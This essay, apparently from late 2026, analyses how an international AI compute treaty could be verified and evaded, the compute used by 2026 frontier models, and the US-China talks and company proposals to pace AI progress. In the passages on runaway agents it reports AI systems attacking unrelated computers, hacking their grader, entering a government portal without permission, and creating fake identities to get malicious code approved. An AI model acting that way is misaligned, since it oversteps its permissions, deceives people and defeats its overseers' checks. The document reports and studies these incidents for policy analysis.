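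A state could try to hide its chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that power and cooling would be manageable for a cluster of 100,000 chips, but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can simply replace a cable or clean a connector, but a sealed capsule would first have to be raised to the surface. Ships laying cables and lowering capsules would also be easy to spot. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised factory.

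#### Inspectors and devices on the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in declared data centres right away. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one. Under one method, the operator keeps a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to see if the results match. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this requires a data centre both sides trust with their secrets, and nobody has built one.

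Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about slowing the connections between groups of chips. Running a language model requires sending only text in and out, whereas chips training a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights. If inspectors let a group of 128 chips exchange one megabyte a second with the outside, the group could exchange 250,000 tokens a second, at four bytes a token. But sending a two-byte correction for each weight of a 100-billion-weight model would take more than two days, and training may involve many thousands of such exchanges. Better ways to compress or postpone the exchanges would weaken this method, which is one reason the MIRI draft bans research on training across scattered sites.

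A chip could also help to verify its location. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This works only while the chip's signing key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from another machine.

Other designs put a secure processor beside the AI chip to record or restrict its work, and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such mechanisms and thought versions that could withstand a capable government were another two to five years away.

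#### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The MIRI draft would offer protection and asylum to those who do. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblowers and interviews among the most widely useful methods, since they can expose secret research as well as secret chips. But human sources can be too slow. It took about 15 years for a defector to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, while a cheat with 1,000 chips would need one month to break the treaty.

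### Whether the limits would hold

The hardest problem is accounting for chips that have already been sold. An inventory that was 99.9% complete would still miss about 20,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half. Inspectors had similar trouble accounting for South Africa's uranium.

But a single violation of this kind would not be a disaster. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to become dangerous. The same 20,000 chips would need nearly five months to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would give other countries more time to find them. A hidden stock also wears out if inspectors prevent new chips from being added to it.

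Making chips in a secret factory would be harder than hiding existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert factory cannot make frontier AI chips today, though this might become possible if dangerous models came to need much less compute. China's known factories are a more immediate worry. An American official thought Huawei might make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If someone had diverted 1% of them, those 2,000 chips, running at half the speed used in the earlier examples, could have finished a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. Inspectors would need to be inside the factories and account for chips reported as defective.

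#### Better algorithms

A fixed limit also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year, while the more recent estimate given earlier has it falling to a sixth. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now could be matched within the 10²⁴ limit in 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that experts lower the limit whenever tests show that smaller runs are producing equally capable models. The MIRI draft allows this too, but as the limit falls, inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters, which is the best argument for restricting research as well.

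The treaty itself might slow this kind of progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If that pattern is common, the yearly gains measured at the frontier overstate how quickly models trained with under 10²⁴ operations would improve. The treaty would also prevent researchers from testing new methods in large runs.

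AI systems that do research are a greater threat to the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that existing models could greatly speed up AI development just by running, so they concentrated on training. They warned that if such models appeared, governments would have to monitor what every large cluster was running, which would be more intrusive and much harder. By December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was saying that AI was doing more of the work of improving algorithms and that progress might accelerate even if training runs did not grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A version of the treaty signed now would have to address AI systems that do research from the start.

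#### How much compute Claude needed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and many used "considerably less". In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most", and guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

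The figure does most damage to treaties with high limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposals:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

The training limits in the last two proposals would not have banned most of the 2026 Claude models, although both also cap the speed of a cluster. McCandlish says a threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models if used alone, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for American regulation since June.

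Kaplan's figure makes cheating look easier, though it doesn't directly undermine the MIRI limit, which is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29,000 chips about 100 days, and satellites have a good chance of finding that many chips. If a frontier model needs only 10²⁵ operations, 2,900 chips could train it in the same time, and satellites would probably miss them. Inventing the methods takes much more compute for experiments, but a secret project could copy published methods.

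### Other ways to use the chip supply

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler plan, a moratorium on making AI chips. Satellites and electricity records can show that a chip factory has shut, so rivals would not need to inspect each other's data centres. Barnett and colleagues argue that an early enough moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without rules for existing chips. That depends on the world not yet having enough chips to build dangerous AI, which Kaplan's figure of 20.2 million existing chips makes doubtful. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they could complete about seven runs a day, each of 10²⁶ operations. A moratorium would still prevent much larger runs and limit how widely people could use AI.

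#### A coalition of supplier states

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan hold most of the chokepoints in the chip supply outside the United States, and none of them leads in building frontier models. In principle, they could sell chips and chipmaking machines only to countries that accepted limits on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose rules for the same chokepoints, with licences for chips, caps on production and a global register, but they want a worldwide regime.

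One advantage of such a coalition over American export controls is that it could apply the same conditions to the United States and China. In the two-country game, it could cut both countries' payoff from building alone. A country that complied could keep buying chips, much as compliant countries could keep trading under the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

The coalition would also be fragile. The United States could retaliate by withholding the technology that ASML and TSMC need, or the military protection that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan rely on, so the plan probably needs American consent. If the United States joined but exempted itself, the coalition would be a larger version of the existing export controls and would have the same weaknesses.

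#### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that needs no treaty. In Barnett and colleagues' summary, states would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it, while keeping chips and model weights away from rogue groups. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat lowers the payoff from building alone, and it could work between countries that would never agree to inspections.

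As Teague and colleagues point out, the threat is credible only if a state can find its rival's chips. Hidden clusters are therefore as much of a problem here as under a treaty. A country that expected an attack would have good reason to scatter its chips or put them underground. States have not agreed on the point at which AI becomes destabilising, so one government might attack a project that the other considered harmless. An attack might also come too late, since bombing a data centre does not erase copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

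Sabotage has worked to some extent before. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the cyberattack that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, and the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between two nuclear powers. The MIRI draft also relies on the threat of attack as a last resort, though countries would publish the limits in advance and try sanctions and inspections first.

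Larsen and Dean (2026) would begin with a temporary slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they roughly estimate that limiting AI companies to using 15% of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to make AI safe, and would use the time to set up a more durable agreement, such as the MIRI treaty.

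### Costs of a halt and the danger of abuse

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

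People who think the danger is small, or who expect AI to develop gradually, see a halt of several decades as an enormous loss. It would delay new medicines and scientific discoveries, and people who died in the meantime would never benefit from them. The draft would reduce this loss by allowing specialised systems for medicine and science, but it would still rule out stronger general-purpose models, which can help in fields where nobody thought to build a specialised system.

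Governments could also abuse the powers the treaty gives them. They would know where every large cluster was and what it was doing, and could punish people for publishing or teaching certain ideas. A government could use the same records to find its critics or favour a friendly company. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand government authority over AI, but argue that controlling dangerous models after their release would require even more intrusion.

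Scher and colleagues reply that racing ahead is more likely to produce tyranny, because a successful developer could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and obey its makers, but weaker if progress is slower, since the surveillance would begin at once and the danger it was meant to prevent might be decades away.

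The suggested safeguards are narrow powers, openness and control by several countries, but the draft gives the final say to the United States and China. Together, they could amend the treaty for every member without a vote by the others, grant each other exemptions, and agree to less intrusive inspection of their most sensitive sites. Joining would require Switzerland to stop training models like Apertus, under rules that those two countries could rewrite, and refusing to join would leave it unable to buy the chips.

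## The US-China talks and the AI companies' proposals to slow down, 2026

Scher and colleagues' treaty would require the United States and China to agree on almost every decision. In 2026 the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which is much less than the treaty would require. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, which were racing each other to build stronger models, also proposed ways to slow down. By early December neither country had accepted a limit on AI development.

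### Faster progress and runaway agents

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

The effect grows as people do less of the work. If AI does a share *s* of the research *k* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. With AI that works ten times as fast as people:

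| Share of the work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Going from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the speed. Real gains would be smaller because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the think tank IFP, they argued that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would bring serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. These employees know more than outsiders about unreleased models, though the signers are presumably more worried than colleagues who didn't sign.

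Amodei's other reason for slowing down was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Without being asked to, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its work. The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That timeline is his personal judgement, and other experts might well give a longer one.

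ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports two other cases: an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission in June, and an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Incidents like these give rival governments a common interest, since agents that escape from a company in one country can attack computers in any other.

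### Amodei's three steps

The September essay calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more useful to study, and the essay argues that an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. It proposes three steps:

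1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

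Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The idea comes partly from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The second step needs help from governments, because competition law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, which would make some of the coordination legally difficult.

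Embedded evaluators would help verify an agreement between companies, but would be less useful for one between countries. The essay suggests organisations such as METR, an American group that tests AI models. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American group's report on an American company, and would probably want their own inspectors, which the MIRI treaty provides for.

#### The November sequel

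Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines an American law instead. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Anthropic delayed a training run and volunteered to observe a 14-day wait. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

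How much a wait slows progress depends on what the company may do in the meantime. Suppose it normally finishes a model every 90 days. If it can work on the next model during the wait, each model comes out later but they arrive as often as before. If work on the next model cannot start until the wait is over, the effect is much larger:

| Wait | Time between models | Speed compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
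| None | 90 days | 100% |
| 14 days | 104 days | 87% |
| 60 days | 150 days | 60% |
| 90 days | 180 days | 50% |

A 14-day wait would therefore slow development only modestly under either rule. A 90-day wait could halve the pace, but only if it also applied to using the new model to build its successor.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with much of the proposed law but doubts the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes its competitors will adopt its safety practices, a strategy that works best if Anthropic is the leading company. Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to lead also pushes its rivals to go faster, and that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

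### OpenAI's pause and the dispute over perplexity

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

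The September pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the lag Raschka measured for open-weight models at the start of December. The pause is good evidence that a leading company can briefly stop its most important work and then resume it. A year-long pause would be much harder, since investors and customers would have time to leave.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The plan resembles what Carlsmith calls green-lighting and has the same problem of deciding who judges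 the safeguards.

#### What perplexity measures

The yardstick that OpenAI suggested, an idea of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually does. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

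perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. A model choosing at random among four tokens each time would get the same score. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

Perplexity is attractive as a basis for limits because developers already measure it and it tends to fall smoothly as they add data and compute. An ordinary benchmark becomes useless once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, but perplexity can keep falling as models get slightly better at predicting text.

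On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued against relying on perplexity. Kaplan said that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Extra post-training, like the work that turned Moonshot's K3 into K3.1 Pro, can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more powerful. It could even make a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages to create more room under the limit.

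A less serious problem is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage a total probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. Their perplexities would be e² (7.4) and e^1.67 (5.3), though they predict the passage equally well. A regulator could correct for this by calculating perplexity per character instead of per token.

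Kaplan's main objection seems right, and it would apply to a treaty as much as to an agreement between companies. Perplexity might still be useful as a measure alongside compute and tests of dangerous abilities. Both companies have commercial reasons to prefer a measure that leaves them more room than their rivals, so it would be better for an outside body to set the limits.

### The September summit

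American and Chinese leaders were at first hostile to slowing AI development. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of spreading fear to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The American team, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

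After Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term.

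The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains the same two promises in nearly the same words but uses the term AI throughout. The promises are the seventh item, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas. The list also says that the two militaries will conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing crises.

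The dialogue and the channel are the firmest results of the year's diplomacy because the two texts match so closely. But they include few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

If an experimental model escaped from a Chinese company and began copying itself onto computers in several countries, a warning within an hour could let American companies block it. But the warning would also reveal that the company had such a model and had lost control of it. Without an agreed definition of an incident, officials could easily persuade themselves that they had nothing to report.

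China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two presidents had agreed at the summit to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The Chinese list of results does not include that promise.

### Trump's rejection of joint safety work and the White House accord

Days after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

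On 28 September, China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and also welcomed talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that on 23 October Wang, China's top diplomat, called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that would apply everywhere.

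At home, the Trump administration relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) adds that the accord leaves open putting the promises into law later.

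Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, saying the accord encouraged industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Both can be true, because audits could make it easier to enforce a limit on the pace of AI if Congress ever set one, but a company can keep every auditing promise and still build stronger models as fast as it can.

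### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". It does not say that Trump agreed. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

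EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. But he also said, without giving details, that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Trump meant an arrangement between the two countries rather than global rules.

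The most specific claim came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The two governments had put a similar promise about nuclear weapons into writing in 2024.

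| Result | Who stated it | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Both governments, in writing | None directly |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | None directly |
| Joint work against misuse | Wang, in September | None directly |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, in November | Unknown |
| AI under human control | Xi, in the Chinese account | Unknown |
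| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, on television | None, since it limits use |

None of these results would make a company in either country train a smaller model or wait longer before training the next one. The incident channel could still be important, because governments that have exchanged accurate warnings for a year or two would have more reason to believe each other about larger matters.

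#### Concern among Chinese officials

An essay published in November by *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is evidence that at least part of the Chinese government takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously, which some Americans doubt. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway recursive self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

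The essay does not set policy, and its warning also supports China's case for giving the United Nations a larger role. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, so it would be an odd place for propaganda meant to slow down American companies. In the two-country game, a government becomes more willing to hold back as it takes the danger of losing control more seriously. The essay suggests that China may be moving in that direction, though Chinese companies have shown no sign of slowing down.

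### How long a three-month lead lasts

The United States could slow down for a while without China and still stay ahead. How long depends on its lead and on the speed of both countries. Take a lead of three months, close to the lag that Raschka measured in December, and count speed as a fraction of the normal pace. Then:

months until the follower draws level = lead / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

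If the leader stops completely and the follower continues at normal speed, a three-month lead lasts 3/(1 − 0), or three months. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the lead lasts 3/(1 − 0.5), or six months. If something also holds the follower to 80% of its normal speed, the lead lasts 3/(0.8 − 0.5), or ten months, which is four months longer.

This assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader. Let *c*, as before, be the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader, *v* the leader's speed, and *f* the speed at which the follower would go if the leader kept to its normal pace. The follower's actual speed is then *f* × (1 − *c* + *cv*). The table shows how many months the lead lasts:

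| Leader | Follower's speed before the effect of copying | *c* = 0 | *c* = ¼ | *c* = ½ | *c* = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Normal | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Half speed | Normal | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Half speed | 80% | 10 | 15 | 30 | Never runs out |

For example, if *c* is one half and the leader slows to half speed, the follower slows to 75% of its normal speed. If controls also slow the follower by a fifth, its speed falls to 60%, only slightly above the leader's, and it needs two and a half years to catch up.

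These figures are optimistic for the leader, because a follower might continue at full speed until it had copied all the leader's existing work. The lead would then last three, six or ten months whatever the value of *c*. The follower's dependence on the leader would matter only after it caught up. If it could manage only half speed by itself, it would then stay level with a leader at half speed, because it would have nothing further to copy. The truth probably lies between the two versions.

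The American lead may be longer than three months, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. But recursive self-improvement could make the lead offer less protection than its length suggests. Suppose research doubles in speed once a model passes some threshold, and the leader stops just short of it. The follower reaches the same point three months later. If it keeps going while the leader remains stopped, then in another three months it will be ahead by what would have taken six months at the old pace. A badly timed halt would therefore hurt a leader much more near such a threshold, which is why some people are alarmed by the same three-month lead that reassures others.

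### Slowing together while keeping the controls

In his November essay, Amodei says the United States should coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He argues that American companies can risk slowing down only if Chinese ones cannot overtake them in the meantime. Anthropic argues more broadly that democracies have a large lead in compute and should not squander it.

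As the ten-month example shows, if China refused to slow down, the controls would give the United States more time for safety work and make the failure of the talks less dangerous. American negotiators could then propose a joint slowdown without risking their country's position if China said no. Amodei supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

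Nobody knows whether the controls could hold China's AI progress to 80% of its normal speed. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would halve China's compute in 2027, but this would not necessarily halve the speed of progress, which also depends on algorithms, data and copying. The November chip rule is also too recent to have affected any published model.

Mowshowitz accepts that there are ways to restrain China, but thinks worries about China should carry less weight than they usually do. He thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions now. The table supports this for modest measures. The stricter version of a 14-day wait would slow American progress to 87% of its normal speed. At that pace, a three-month lead would last almost two years, even if China depends on no new American work.

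#### Whether tighter controls undermine the talks

Critics reply that China will not trust a country that proposes a joint slowdown while trying to force China to slow down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach could lead to conflict and upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip restrictions among the threats to the improved relationship after Shenzhen.

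So far the controls have not stopped the talks. The United States tightened its rules on rented chips just before the November meeting, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. But a binding limit would require China to give up a great deal, while polite talks require it to give up almost nothing, so suspicion that the United States wanted to keep China behind could matter much more when negotiating a limit.

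An equal slowdown would keep China behind. If the United States led by three months and both countries slowed to half speed, China would remain three months of normal progress behind and would need six months to reach the point where the United States already was. Chinese negotiators would recognise the problem that Japan's navy had with its 60% ratio in 1922. The offer would look even worse if the controls stayed in place after China accepted the limit.

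One solution would be to let China catch up first. The United States could go at half speed for six months while China continued at normal speed, and then both could keep to half speed, but few American politicians would accept that. Another would be to compensate China, for instance with chips for medicine or weather forecasting in data centres that both countries could inspect. Those chips could also help China train stronger models, so the inspections would have to be in place before the chips were supplied.

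The two governments might find a temporary freeze easier to agree on. In the trade truce, each mostly suspended its newest restrictions and kept the older ones. A similar deal on AI would keep the existing chip controls, and the United States would promise not to add more as long as China reported serious incidents and disclosed its largest training runs. American companies would disclose theirs too. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. That work could provide the rules for these disclosures.
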